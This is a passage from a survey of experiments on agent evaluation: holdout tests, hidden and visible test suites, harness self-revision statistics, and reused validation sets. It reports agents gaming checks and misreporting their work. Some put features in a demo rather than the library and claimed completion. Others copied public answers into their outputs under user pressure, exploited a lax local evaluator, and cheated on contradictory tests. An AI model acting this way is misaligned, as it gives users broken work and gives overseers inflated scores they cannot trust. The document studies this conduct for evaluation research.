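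## Experiments that change what the agent sees or is asked for

A large gap between visible and hidden scores does not show what caused it. To find a cause, researchers can give the same agents the same tasks and change only what the agents see or what the instructions ask for. Zhao and colleagues did this in SpecBench by adding combined-feature tests to the visible suite. Of three other studies, one let agents run tests whose code they could not read, one told models to ignore tests in the prompt, and one had a simulated user keep demanding a higher score.

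### Hidden tests that the agent could run

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) at Microsoft asked two coding agents to rebuild a React data table in Angular, another framework for web interfaces. The agents had to deliver it as a library, a set of reusable parts that other programmers can put into their own applications. The original code, about 5,800 lines, served as the specification. Both agents ran in GitHub's Copilot CLI, one with Claude Opus 4.7 and the other with GPT-5.5.

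The researchers had 222 tests that operate the table in a web browser, for example by clicking a column header and checking the order of the rows. The React original passes them all. No agent could read the tests' source code. Each agent did the task three times in each of three conditions, which makes 18 runs:

- *No access.* The agent checked its work however it liked, and the researchers ran the 222 tests afterwards.
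- *Access with a warning.* The agent could run the tests as often as it liked and saw the name and verdict of each one. The prompt described them as "a development aid, not as the goal".
- *Access without the warning.* The prompt told the agent to check its work with the tests, and to stop once they passed and it had covered what the task required.

| Agent | Condition | Tests passed, of 222 | Library parts unused or missing, of 4 |
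|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | No access | 177, 165, 189 | – |
| Claude | Access with a warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude | Access without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| GPT | No access | 148, 166, 173 | – |
| GPT | Access with a warning | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| GPT | Access without the warning | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

Of the 12 runs with access to the tests, 11 used them and finished with scores of 221 or 222. In the remaining run, GPT-5.5 never ran the suite, finished in about nine minutes and scored 161. Judged by the scores alone, access to the tests solved the problem.

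### The library behind the demo

A browser test can only operate a library through a demo, a web page that displays the library's parts, so an agent had to build one before it could run the tests. The agent could then write the sorting code in the library and call it from the demo, or write it directly in the demo. The tests pass either way, but a programmer who installs the library can't use code that is only in the demo.

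Ma and colleagues therefore audited four parts of each library: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. For each part, they checked whether the library implemented it and whether the demo called that code. In seven of the 12 runs with access, the demo contained its own version of at least one part. Across those seven runs, the library had a version that the demo didn't use in 12 cases and had no version in eight. One GPT run produced a single file of 1,758 lines and no library, yet passed 221 tests. Another ended with a message that the component library was complete, although three of the four parts were missing.

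To confirm the audit, the researchers disabled parts of the library by replacing a working function with one that did nothing, then reran the relevant tests. For all 12 unused parts, every test that had passed still passed. In a Claude run whose demo did call the library, disabling the resizing code reduced the number of resizing tests passed from 29 to 17. In two similar checks, disabling navigation code that the demos used also made tests fail.

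Access did help in some runs. In four of Claude's six runs with access, the demo used the library for all four parts and passed every test, while the libraries Claude built without access passed at most 189. But none of the six runs included the file needed to publish the library as a package or any test files written by the agent, and the tests did not check for either. All three libraries Claude built without access included that file and 10 or 11 test files written by the agent.

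The warning may have helped Claude, since both of its affected runs came from the condition without it. But if two of the six runs would have been affected regardless of the warning, there was a one-in-five chance that both would fall in that condition. The warning did not prevent the problem in GPT's runs, where both runs that used the tests left three parts of the library unused.

The runs without access are a weaker comparison than they look. Ma and colleagues record no unused parts in them, but they wrote the demos for these runs themselves and made them call the libraries. They report that none of the six agents delivered a demo, although one agent's final message describes one with sorting and selection. If that demo existed, its code would show whether an agent also bypasses its library when it has no test results to optimize for.

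### Hidden source code and hidden results

Some of the test names are quite informative, although Ma and colleagues argue that hiding the tests' source code ruled out leakage because a test's name shows nothing about how the test checks a behaviour. One name gives the exact height of a table cell, 34 pixels, and another gives the number of clicks that returns a column to ascending order. The agents could have found these facts in the React code, but the list of names also showed them which of the table's many details would count towards the score. One GPT agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe".

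A test suite is a holdout only if its results are also hidden from the agent revising the software. The 222 tests were a holdout in the runs without access to them, but not in the 11 runs that used them, where Claude ran them between 35 and 114 times per run. A score of 222 after that many attempts shows that the agent kept working until they all passed. Because those runs had no holdout left, the researchers needed the audit to find out what the agents had built.

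More browser tests of the same kind might not have exposed the problem, because the code in the demos worked and would probably have passed new tests of sorting or selection. A better holdout would have connected each library to a demo that the agent had not written, as the researchers did for the runs without access. This would also have shown whether the unused code worked, since the 222 tests never ran it.

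A tester can let an agent query hidden tests while revealing much less. *BackendForge* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build the server side of applications, lets an agent ask whether its program passes the final tests, without revealing the tests' names or the requests they make. This helped, but DeepSeek V4 Pro still failed 49 of the 56 tasks. On one task it stopped after nine failing verdicts, although it had queries left. In the repair experiments, a model could keep trying patches against pass-or-fail feedback until a wrong one passed. That is harder when a large suite must pass as a whole, because repeated failures reveal little about any single test.

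### Tests in the prompt, with and without permission

In *Artificial or Just Artful?*, Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025) varied whether the prompt included the tests and whether it told the model not to use them. They used 148 hard Python tasks, with 854 tests in total, from the programming benchmark BigCodeBench. Five models each wrote five solutions per task in five conditions: with no tests, with all the tests, with about half of them, and with each of those two sets plus the instruction "You must NOT use them to write your code".

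The table gives the percentage of tasks that a model solved in one attempt. A solution had to pass all of a task's tests, including any the model had not seen.

| Model | No tests | All tests | All tests, use forbidden | Half the tests | Half the tests, use forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 24.3 | 50.7 | 50.0 | 41.2 | 40.5 |
| Phi-4 | 23.6 | 54.7 | 56.8 | 42.6 | 39.9 |
| OpenCoder | 17.6 | 37.8 | 38.5 | 29.7 | 31.1 |
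| Ministral | 15.5 | 37.2 | 37.8 | 29.1 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 24.4 | 49.2 | 52.4 | 39.5 | 37.8 |

Seeing all the tests roughly doubled every model's success rate. Telling the models not to use the tests they saw changed the rate by no more than about three points in either direction, but it made Ministral's programs look less influenced by the tests. They differed from those it wrote without tests by about 18 lines on average, compared with about 41 when it was allowed to use the tests.

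Many of the tasks were vague and the tests made them clearer, so the gains do not show overfitting. One task asked for a program that reads data from "a given URL or local file". Without the tests, every model wrote a program that took an ordinary file path. The tests used addresses beginning with "file://", and models shown the tests wrote programs that handled local files only in that form. These programs fit the tests better but would fail for a user who typed an ordinary path.

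Ben Sghaier and colleagues also found hard-coding, by which they mean that pieces of the tests appeared in the solution. One task required an error when a file contained no data on countries. After seeing a test that used an empty list of countries, OpenCoder wrote code that treated missing data as an empty list, so the program never raised the error and failed. When OpenCoder saw only half the tests, its solution passed. In another task, Qwen copied the way a test used a Python function and got a wrong answer. Copying from the tests lowered the score in both cases, unlike the lookup table in SpecBench's compiler task. Ben Sghaier and colleagues report no overfitting to weak test suites.

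Seeing the tests also affected program structure. For a task that produces a data file, Phi-4 wrote four separate functions when it saw no tests and a nearly flat program when it did. Both versions passed. This resembles the missing package files and unit tests in the Microsoft study. But the Phi-4 example comes from a manual reading of just over 30 tasks, chosen because their code varied a great deal between conditions, so it does not show how common the pattern is.

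In the conditions where the model saw half the tests, the other half could have served as a true holdout, but Ben Sghaier and colleagues report only the pass rate on the whole suite, so readers cannot compare the two halves. The extra tasks solved might include some where the model's program would have passed the hidden tests anyway and the model needed help only with the visible ones. The models are also small and now old, and each wrote its solution in one step, without revising it.

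In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), agents build a whole code repository from a written description. Revealing the full test suite to the agents raised their scores substantially, but the overall score still did not exceed 60%.

### A user who keeps asking for a higher score

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Public Score*, studied a revision loop with a true holdout. Agents improved machine-learning programs, such as one that predicts which Titanic passengers survived. Each task had training data, a public evaluation set and a private one. The agent's workspace contained the correct answers for the public set, but the agent never saw the private set or its score on it. After each round, a simulated user reported the public score and demanded a better one.

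In a pilot, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each did five runs of a task to predict income from census data, with at most ten rounds per run. All ten runs reached 100% accuracy on the public set but averaged about 81% on the private set. In every run, the agent used the public answers as a shortcut. GPT-5.4 first did so after an average of 1.4 rounds and Claude after 3.6.

The main experiment had 34 tasks and 13 models, with three runs of up to 30 rounds for each combination. GPT-5.4, used as a judge, flagged 403 of the 1,326 runs (30%) for code that exploited the public answers. (The paper's conclusion gives 462, but the lower number fits its other figures better.) On a sample of 214 rounds, the judge agreed with human annotators 92% of the time, and 15 of its 17 errors were missed exploits, so the true rate is probably somewhat higher.

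Every task had at least one exploitative run, but the rates varied widely between models. Chen and colleagues report exploitation in 97.1% of GPT-5.4's runs, 64.7% of Claude Opus 4.6's, and none of Llama 3.3 70B's. Models that did better on the private sets also tended to exploit the public ones more often. Among exploitative runs, the first exploit came at a median of round 7 for GPT models and round 10 for Claude models. The GPT models mostly copied the answers into their output, while the Claude models more often trained on them.

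The private score shows how much a shortcut harmed the program. On a task of locating characters in images of old Japanese script, Claude Opus 4.6 converted the public answers into predictions, and its program scored 1.00 on the public set and 0.00 on the private one. On a task of writing out Russian text in full, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also copied the public answers and scored 1.00, but its private score was 0.97. A run that avoided the shortcut scored 0.97 on both sets, so the shortcut inflated Sonnet's public score without making its program worse.

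The default prompt did not prohibit this use of the answers. Its instruction was to improve the benchmark score "while respecting the task contract". An engineer might reasonably train a final model on every labelled example available, which makes the public score meaningless but may improve the model. Copying answers into the output is harder to defend because it does not improve the model.

Chen and colleagues then varied the tone of the user's messages. They ran each of four agents once on each of three tasks, so each row below describes 12 runs.

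| Pressure from the user | Runs with an exploit by round 5 | Average round of first exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 | 19.7 |
| Medium | 7 | 8.2 |
| High (the default) | 9 | 4.1 |
| Very high, with swearing | 5 | 12.2 |

If pressure had no effect, a difference as large as 3 against 9 would arise about 4% of the time. This suggests that pressure matters, but the harshest messages do not fit the pattern. Some of the low-pressure messages also asked for a "clean improvement", which could discourage shortcuts by itself. And every run had a demanding user, so the experiment cannot show how many agents would have used the answers without one.

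Other studies provide little evidence that pressure has a strong effect. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave five models 20 small coding tasks, each with one test that contradicted the specification. They had registered their predictions in advance, and the effect of pressure was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) used three puzzle games and found that threats and promises affected reward hacking less than expected.

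### Instructions that forbid the shortcut

Explicit rules had a larger effect than pressure in some of these experiments. Chen and colleagues tried two additions to their default prompt, again with 12 runs each. One told agents to treat the public answers as a held-out test. The other forbade using those answers for training, tuning or direct prediction. Ozer and Nti added a sentence giving the specification priority over any test that contradicted it.

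In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) also used tests that contradict the specification, so a model can pass them all only by cheating. Their strictest prompt told the model to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and compared matched runs with and without a prompt about valid results.

| Added instruction | Shortcuts without it | Shortcuts with it |
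|---|---|---|
| Do not use the public answers (Chen and colleagues) | 12 of 12 runs | 1 of 12 |
| Treat the public answers as a held-out test (Chen and colleagues) | 12 of 12 runs | 9 of 12 |
| The specification takes priority (Ozer and Nti) | 65% to 100% of episodes for five models, none for two | 0 of 280 episodes |
| Stop and explain flawed tests, GPT-5 (Zhong and colleagues) | 92% of tasks | 1% |
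| Stop and explain flawed tests, o3 (Zhong and colleagues) | Over 85% of tasks | 33% |
| Validity prompt (*BAITBENCH*) | 337 of 552 runs | 309 of 552 |

The most successful instructions either name the forbidden act or specify whether to follow the tests or the specification when they conflict. That may be why they worked, since an agent required to pass every test and follow the specification cannot do both when they disagree. The wording about a held-out test left more room for interpretation. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 concluded that it should not train on the public answers, then copied them into its output.

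General appeals seem to do less. In *BAITBENCH*, 282 pairs of runs contained reward hacking both with and without the prompt. Among the pairs where researchers could compare the agents' explanations, the share in which the agent openly recognized the result as invalid rose from 10% to 27% with the prompt, but the agents still submitted it. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) tested a short general instruction against reward hacking, and six of eight models still sometimes reward hacked. These comparisons involve different models and tasks, so the wording may not explain all of the difference. Chen and colleagues' ban worked well, but 12 runs are too few to show how often it would fail in regular use.

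### Which causes the experiments separate

Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison, changing only the prompt. Showing a model the tests made its programs more likely to pass those tests, and this held for all five models across 148 tasks. Without separate results for the hidden half, the comparison cannot show whether the programs improved on anything else.

The Microsoft study is closer to real software work, but it had only three runs per agent and condition, all on one task. Agents with access to the tests also received example pages from the React version and had to build a demo before they could run a test. Either change could have shifted their attention from the library to the demo. Asking some agents for a demo while withholding the test results would separate the effect of the results from that of building a demo.

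In all 1,326 of Chen and colleagues' runs, the answers were exposed and a user kept asking for more, so the overall rate of exploitation does not show how much either condition contributed. The evidence about pressure and instructions comes only from the sets of 12 runs. Leaving the answers in the workspace is somewhat artificial, since a careful team could remove them.

Zhong and colleagues separately varied agents' access to the tests and the feedback they received. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating almost to zero, partly because an agent is unlikely to match a wrong answer it hasn't seen, but it also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks. Letting agents read but not edit the tests restored those scores and stopped agents from altering the tests, though they could still write special cases for them. Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average pass rate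 across all models from 80% to 83% on solvable tasks, and the average cheating rate from 33% to 38% on impossible ones.

Hiding all the tests therefore has a drawback, and it is probably greatest on long projects, where engineers normally rely on feedback. Desai and colleagues found that completely hidden tests could force them to write overly specific instructions for such projects. In most of their tasks, agents can use a set of visible checks freely while they work, and stricter hidden checks decide the final score.

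## Before-and-after trials of agents that revise their own harness

Several studies from 2026 tested agents on the same hidden tasks before and after the agents' harnesses were revised, with different results. One found gains in all nine combinations of model and benchmark it tried. Another found an average change of zero on tasks not used in the revisions. The significance of either result depends partly on how many verdicts changed and how much an agent's results vary by chance.

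### Only changed verdicts count

Suppose a holdout has 200 fixtures. The new version passes 14 that the old one failed and fails 6 that the old one passed, a net gain of 8 fixtures, or 4 percentage points. As in REUSE's test, the other 180 fixtures do not count, because their results did not change.

If the revision had made no overall difference, each of the 20 changed fixtures would have been equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The two-sided p-value is the chance of a split at least this lopsided in either direction:

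p = 2 × P(Bin(20, ½) ≥ 14) = 2 × 60,460 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.115

Luck alone would produce such a split about one time in nine. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results. The same net gain can be much stronger or weaker evidence, depending on how many verdicts changed:

| Newly passing | Newly failing | Net gain, in points | Two-sided p-value |
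|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 4 | 0.008 |
| 14 | 6 | 4 | 0.115 |
| 54 | 46 | 4 | 0.48 |

The exact test is conservative, and Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend a "mid-p" version that counts only half the probability of the observed split. For a split of 14 to 6, it gives a p-value of 0.078, still above the usual 0.05 threshold.

A tester can also estimate how large an improvement has to be before the holdout is likely to detect it. If a share d of n fixtures change their verdict, the smallest true difference that a 5% test would detect 80% of the time is about

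2.8 × √(d/n)

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) applies this formula to 200 questions, 35 of which changed verdict, and gets 8.3 points. With 20 changed verdicts, the result is 6.3 points. At that 10% rate of change, detecting a true gain of 4 points would take about 490 fixtures.

### Why agents need repeated runs

An ordinary program usually gets the same result each time it runs a test, but an agent with an unchanged harness can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, because the language model's output is partly random. Suppose an unchanged agent has a 50% chance of passing each of 40 of the 200 fixtures and always gets the same result on the other 160. Two runs would then disagree on 20 fixtures on average, as many as in the example above.

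*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this variation in 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, with three models and two harnesses. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The standard deviation was still more than 1.5 points with the temperature set to zero, which is meant to remove the model's random choices. A reported gain of 2 or 3 points from single runs may therefore be noise.

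*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that even a small p-value from one run of each system cannot show that the methods behind them differ. The coin-toss calculation accounts for random variation between independent attempts, but not for conditions that affect a whole run, such as a slow server that causes many timeouts. It also doesn't account for luck in the revision loop, which might produce a worse harness the next time. Repeating the test runs helps with conditions that affect a whole run, but only repeating the entire revision loop helps with luck in the loop.

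Repeated attempts at a task do not count as extra tasks. Running 21 tasks twice gives a steadier result for those 21 tasks, but it doesn't show how the agent would do on others. A tester should therefore average the attempts at each task before comparing versions.

### Self-Harness step by step

In Self-Harness, where models revise their own harnesses, Zhang and colleagues kept the model and the scoring fixed, so any change in the results came from the harness or from chance. In each round:

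1. The agent attempts every visible and hidden task twice with the current harness.
2. The system examines the failed visible tasks. It groups failures that share the same final error, the same underlying behavior by the agent, and the same causal link between them.
3. The model reads these groups, the editable parts of the harness, examples of behavior to preserve, and summaries of earlier edits. It then proposes several small edits, each aimed at one kind of failure.
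4. The system tests each edit separately on the visible and hidden tasks, again with two attempts per task.
5. The gate accepts an edit if neither total falls and at least one rises. The system merges the accepted edits into the next harness.

The model never sees the hidden tasks. The published algorithm merges accepted edits without first testing the combination, which is a weakness because two edits that help separately could interfere with each other. The resulting lower score would then become the next round's baseline.

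The initial harness had a short prompt and basic tools for files and shell commands. Zhang and colleagues tested three models on Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks), SWE-bench Verified, and AppWorld, where agents use simulated apps such as payment and music services. The table gives the percentage of attempts that passed before and after the revisions.

| Benchmark | Model | Visible tasks | Hidden tasks |
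|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | MiniMax M2.5 | 43.0 → 50.0 | 40.5 → 61.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 15.1 → 36.0 | 23.8 → 38.1 |
| Terminal-Bench | GLM-5 | 47.7 → 57.0 | 42.9 → 57.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | MiniMax M2.5 | 51.5 → 58.2 | 34.8 → 40.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20.1 → 42.5 | 18.2 → 39.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | GLM-5 | 53.7 → 58.2 | 48.5 → 50.0 |
| AppWorld | MiniMax M2.5 | 51.7 → 62.8 | 45.6 → 55.0 |
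| AppWorld | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25.0 → 60.0 | 20.0 → 44.4 |
| AppWorld | GLM-5 | 47.8 → 92.2 | 41.1 → 77.8 |

On average, the pass rate rose by 17.9 points on the visible tasks and 16.6 on the hidden ones, so the visible-holdout gap barely widened. The largest hidden gain was GLM-5's on AppWorld, plausibly because its revised harness added rules that many AppWorld tasks need. In one payment task, the agent had read only the first page of transactions and had given a written answer that the task did not ask for. The revised harness instructed it to fetch every page and to distinguish requests for action from requests for information, and the agent then updated all 12 records and left the answer empty.

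The smallest hidden gain, GLM-5's on SWE-bench Verified, was one extra pass in 66 attempts.

### How often a useless edit would pass

All nine combinations improved on both sets of tasks, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the gate blocks any edit that lowers either total. The paper does not estimate how often an edit with no effect would pass the gate, but its published percentages are enough for a rough estimate.

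On Terminal-Bench, the percentages fit 43 visible and 21 hidden tasks, each attempted twice, for 86 and 42 attempts. Assume that all attempts are independent and that the edit leaves the pass rates at about 43% and 40%. Each total is then as likely to rise as to fall. If a is the chance that the visible total stays the same and b is the chance that the hidden total does, the edit passes with probability

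(1 + a)/2 × (1 + b)/2 − ab

The last term removes the case in which neither total changes. Here a is about 0.06 and b about 0.09, so about 28% of useless edits would pass.

This estimate treats every task as equally uncertain, but some tasks are so easy or so hard that their results never vary. If only 10 visible and 5 hidden tasks were uncertain, each with an even chance of passing, the probability would be about 0.31.

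The gate still filters edits somewhat. Under the first set of assumptions, it would accept about 55% of edits that truly raised both pass rates by 5 points and about 10% of edits that lowered both by 5 points. REUSE and similar gates make fewer false acceptances by requiring stronger evidence.

A useless edit that passed the gate would, on average, appear to gain about 8 points on the hidden Terminal-Bench tasks through luck. If the final scores come from the same runs that the gate used, they include some of this luck. Rerunning the final harness would remove it, but the gate would still have favored edits that happen to suit those 21 tasks.

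Some of the gains are small enough that they could easily be due to chance. MiniMax M2.5, for example, gained only four passes in 66 hidden attempts on SWE-bench Verified. Other gains are far too large for chance to explain, such as GLM-5's 66 additional passes in 180 hidden attempts on AppWorld.

Zhang and colleagues used the hidden tasks both to select edits and to report the final gains, so these tasks were a holdout for the selection gate rather than a final test set. The study used only 100 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and the other 400 could have provided a final test.

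### A final test with no average gain

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, kept a final test set. They divided the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a version of the benchmark with 28 tasks repaired, into 45 for revising the harness, 10 for choosing the best version, and 34 for the final test. They revised the harness with Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), in which a model reads reports on earlier attempts and edits the harness. They switched off the part of AHE that searches outside sources for harnesses already tuned to the benchmark.

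| Model | Initial harness, % | Revised harness, % | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3 | 64.5 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 72.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4 | 53.0 | −1.4 |
| Average | 63.2 | 63.2 | 0.0 |

Each figure averages two runs, so a change of 1.2 or 1.4 points is about one attempt in 68. When Wang and colleagues doubled the budget for Claude Opus 4.6, its score fell from 63.3% to 63.0%.

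The average of zero would have a 95% margin of about 9 points either way if all attempts were independent and every task equally uncertain. The study could therefore have missed a modest improvement, but it would probably have detected average gains as large as those in Self-Harness on Terminal-Bench.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the revisions severely overfitted the tasks used for the search, but their figures make that hard to establish. In a separate experiment, they revised the harness and measured it on the same 89 tasks, and the average single-attempt score rose by only 2.1 points, so there was little visible gain to lose on new tasks. The edits partly support their view. For example, when the model revised a separate harness for each task, it often recorded facts and command sequences for that task instead of general strategies.

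### Giving the old harness the same budget

Revising a harness involves many attempts at the same tasks, and extra attempts raise the chance of success even if the harness never improves. An agent that solves a task 30% of the time has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five tries (1 − 0.7⁵). An *equal-budget baseline* accounts for this by giving the original harness the same number of attempts as the revision method.

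Wang and colleagues compared four ways of spending five attempts per task. In two, the harness stayed fixed, and the agent either made five separate attempts or saw a summary of each attempt before the next. In the other two, the model revised either one harness for all tasks or a separate harness for each task. The table gives average success rates over the three models. In the first column, the agent chose or produced a final answer without test results. In the second, it had the tests, and a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed.

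| Method | Without tests, % | With tests, any attempt, % |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Five successive attempts | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| One harness revised for all tasks | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| A harness revised for each task | 71.8 | 85.6 |

A single attempt with the initial harness solved about 68% of the tasks, so most of the improvement in the second column comes from having several tries and a reliable way to recognize success. For these tasks, trying again used the budget at least as well as revising the harness did.

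An equal-budget baseline doesn't settle whether a revised harness is worth having, though. Repeated attempts use extra compute on every new task, while a team makes the revision once and can keep using the result. Also, retrying helps only when failures are partly random.

In a trial by Shah and Kathrotia, the initial harness let Gemini 3.8 Flash take only 12 steps per task, and most runs used all 12 rereading large files. It solved two of 40 untouched issues from SWE-bench Lite. Choosing the best of three attempts, without access to the tests, also solved two, at more than twice the cost. A stronger model then revised the harness one part at a time. It shortened old file contents, blocked empty submissions and required the agent to run a test after its last edit. Each change had to pass a check on 20 other issues. The revised harness solved 16 of the 40.

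That gain is too large to attribute to chance in the choice of attempts. At most two issues could have changed from solved to unsolved, and even then the paired test would give a p-value of about 0.001. The gate contributed less to the success rate than this result suggests, because a complete rewrite without a gate solved 17 issues, though it used nearly ten times as many tokens per task. The gate also limited token use, and it rejected a change that raised the step limit from 12 to 18 after the score on its validation tasks fell.

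### Games where transfer was not the aim

Wang and colleagues found that revising the harness worked better in long games. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games in which the agent must discover the rules and the goal, and it scores higher for finishing in fewer moves. In one condition, the agent could revise only its play, while in the other it could also write notes, instructions and tools for later use. It had up to 2,000 moves per game in both conditions.

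Revising the harness raised the average score from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude's score improved in 19 games and fell in 4, which would be very unlikely by chance. GPT-5.6 Terra's score improved in 18 and fell in 6. Claude wrote about 11 tools per game and used them about 130 times, for example to find what had changed between two screens.

On five other games, from the EdgeBench benchmark, the average score rose from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. The agents had 12 hours per game.

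These results measure something different from the final test on Terminal-Bench. The agent revised its harness for the game it was playing, and Wang and colleagues recorded its best score in that game. The purpose was to fit the harness closely to one game, so holding out other games was unnecessary. The scores do not show that a tool written for one game would help in another.

### Why the studies disagree

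Self-Harness and the Terminal-Bench study by Wang and colleagues both started with a very simple harness, but the models in Self-Harness had more room for improvement. Before revision, they passed between 18% and 46% of all their Terminal-Bench attempts, while the models in the other study passed between 54% and 72% on the final test tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that the remaining failures may come from the model's limits, since a shell tool and a basic prompt are enough for most tasks it can solve.

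Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, provide better evidence on this point because they kept the revision method fixed. They used it on repair tasks in eight programming languages with three models, revising on 20 tasks per language and testing once on others. These are some of the success rates on the untouched tasks:

| Model and language | Initial harness, % | Revised harness, % |
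|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, C++ | 12.9 | 87.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Python | 75.0 | 73.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, C++ | 34.3 | 65.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Python | 73.2 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5-mini, C++ | 22.9 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5-mini, Python | 67.9 | 67.9 |

Claude and DeepSeek gained in every language except Python. GPT-5-mini had no statistically significant gain in any language, although it often started with a low score, so a low starting score doesn't guarantee that a new harness will help. Yang and colleagues explain the pattern by the kinds of mistakes each model made. A harness can include instructions to run the right test or check that the code compiles, but GPT-5-mini mostly failed to find the fault or write a correct repair.

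The paper describes 50 test tasks per language with three attempts each, but the percentages above fit about 30 tasks with two attempts each. Even with that smaller sample, the largest gains are much larger than chance would explain.

Many of those gains depended on a quirk of the benchmark. The scoring system adds its own test files to the agent's repair, and scoring fails if the agent has edited the same files. Claude often edited them while adding tests, so correct repairs scored zero. The revised harness included a rule against modifying test files. Of the 256 tasks that the revised harnesses solved more often than before, 81% had involved edits to test files under the initial harness. The rule works on every hidden task because they all use the same scoring system, but it might be unhelpful to a programmer who wants new tests. An untouched test set can show that a rule carries over to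 other tasks in the benchmark, but not that it is useful elsewhere.

A better starting harness would also have reduced the measured gain. A standard human-written harness raised Claude's C++ score from 12.9% to 61.9% without any automatic revision. The automatically revised harnesses matched or beat that standard harness in only 14 of the 24 combinations of model and language.

The revision method may matter too. *HarnessCompass* (2026) compares a new method with AHE, using 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks for revision and the other 450 for testing. The new method, which rejects edits tied to particular tasks, scored 60.4% on the test tasks, and AHE scored 54.7%. The initial harness solved 51.8% of all 500. In the Terminal-Bench study, AHE also chose among its versions using only 10 tasks, so the choice was probably very noisy.

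Gains from revising a harness can carry over to an untouched test set. *HarnessBank* (2026) selects one harness on training tasks and tests it once on sealed tasks. It reports six statistically significant gains, which were 65% to 148% as large as those in training. *RRSI* (2026) limits the size and complexity of edits and runs the finished harness on other benchmarks. The gains reached 6.0 points on the tasks used for revision and 4.3 points on unfamiliar benchmarks.

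Self-Harness and the Terminal-Bench study differ in their models, revision methods, task selection and use of the holdout, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most. Running both methods with the same models and the same three-way split could separate these causes.

### Checking the scorer between phases

More hidden tasks do not help if the program that scores them is wrong, as in Wahi's case of the broken rating code. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* describes HASE, a system in which a model can revise both its solutions and the local evaluator that scores them. Training also changes the model itself. During each phase, the model receives scores only from the local evaluator. Between phases, the system sends selected solutions to an outside evaluator that the model cannot edit.

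One task was to pack circles into a square without overlaps or crossing the boundary. The local evaluator checked that the numbers were valid but did not check for overlaps or the boundary. The model exploited this and got a local score of 35.46, while the outside evaluator gave the same solution zero. HASE saved the solution as a test case, and the model repaired the evaluator by adding the missing checks. A repair counts only if it makes the local evaluator agree with the outside one on more of these saved cases without breaking others.

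In another task, the model had to place 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them was as large as possible. The researchers had deliberately left out the boundary check. The model placed points outside the triangle and got a local score of 0.027 but an external score of zero. After the repair, it eventually found a valid solution that scored 0.036. The false score was lower than a valid solution could achieve, so a rule that flagged only implausibly high scores would have missed it.

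The outside evaluator exposed both faults, and consulting it only between phases gave the model fewer chances to adapt to it. However, its results guided the repairs, so it served as feedback, not as a final test. The evaluators' agreement also applied only to solutions that both had scored. After the first repair to the circle task, their scores agreed until a solution exploited an overlap tolerance that was 10,000 times too loose.

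## Reused validation sets in automated machine-learning research

Machine-learning researchers have reused the same public benchmarks for years, and most of the progress they measured has held up on new data. Competitors on the platform Kaggle have made as many as 35,000 submissions to a single contest with little overfitting. In theory, though, a reviser who sees enough scores from one set of hidden cases can make a useless program look good on them.

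AI agents now do similar research by themselves. They repeatedly revise a training program based on its scores on a validation set, and researchers check the gains on a separate test set. Whether agents can reuse a validation set as safely as people have depends partly on why people's reuse led to so little overfitting.

### New test sets for old benchmarks

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image-recognition models on the benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for almost a decade. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for each in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They drew 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions, and tested existing models on the new sets.

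Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. These are some of the ImageNet results:

| Model | Original images, % | New images, % | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |

The accuracy drops don't follow the pattern expected from overfitting. Later models came after more tuning against the original images, so if that tuning had produced false gains, they should have lost more accuracy on the new images. But the more accurate models lost less, and the ranking hardly changed. Each extra percentage point of accuracy on the original images went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet images and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 images.

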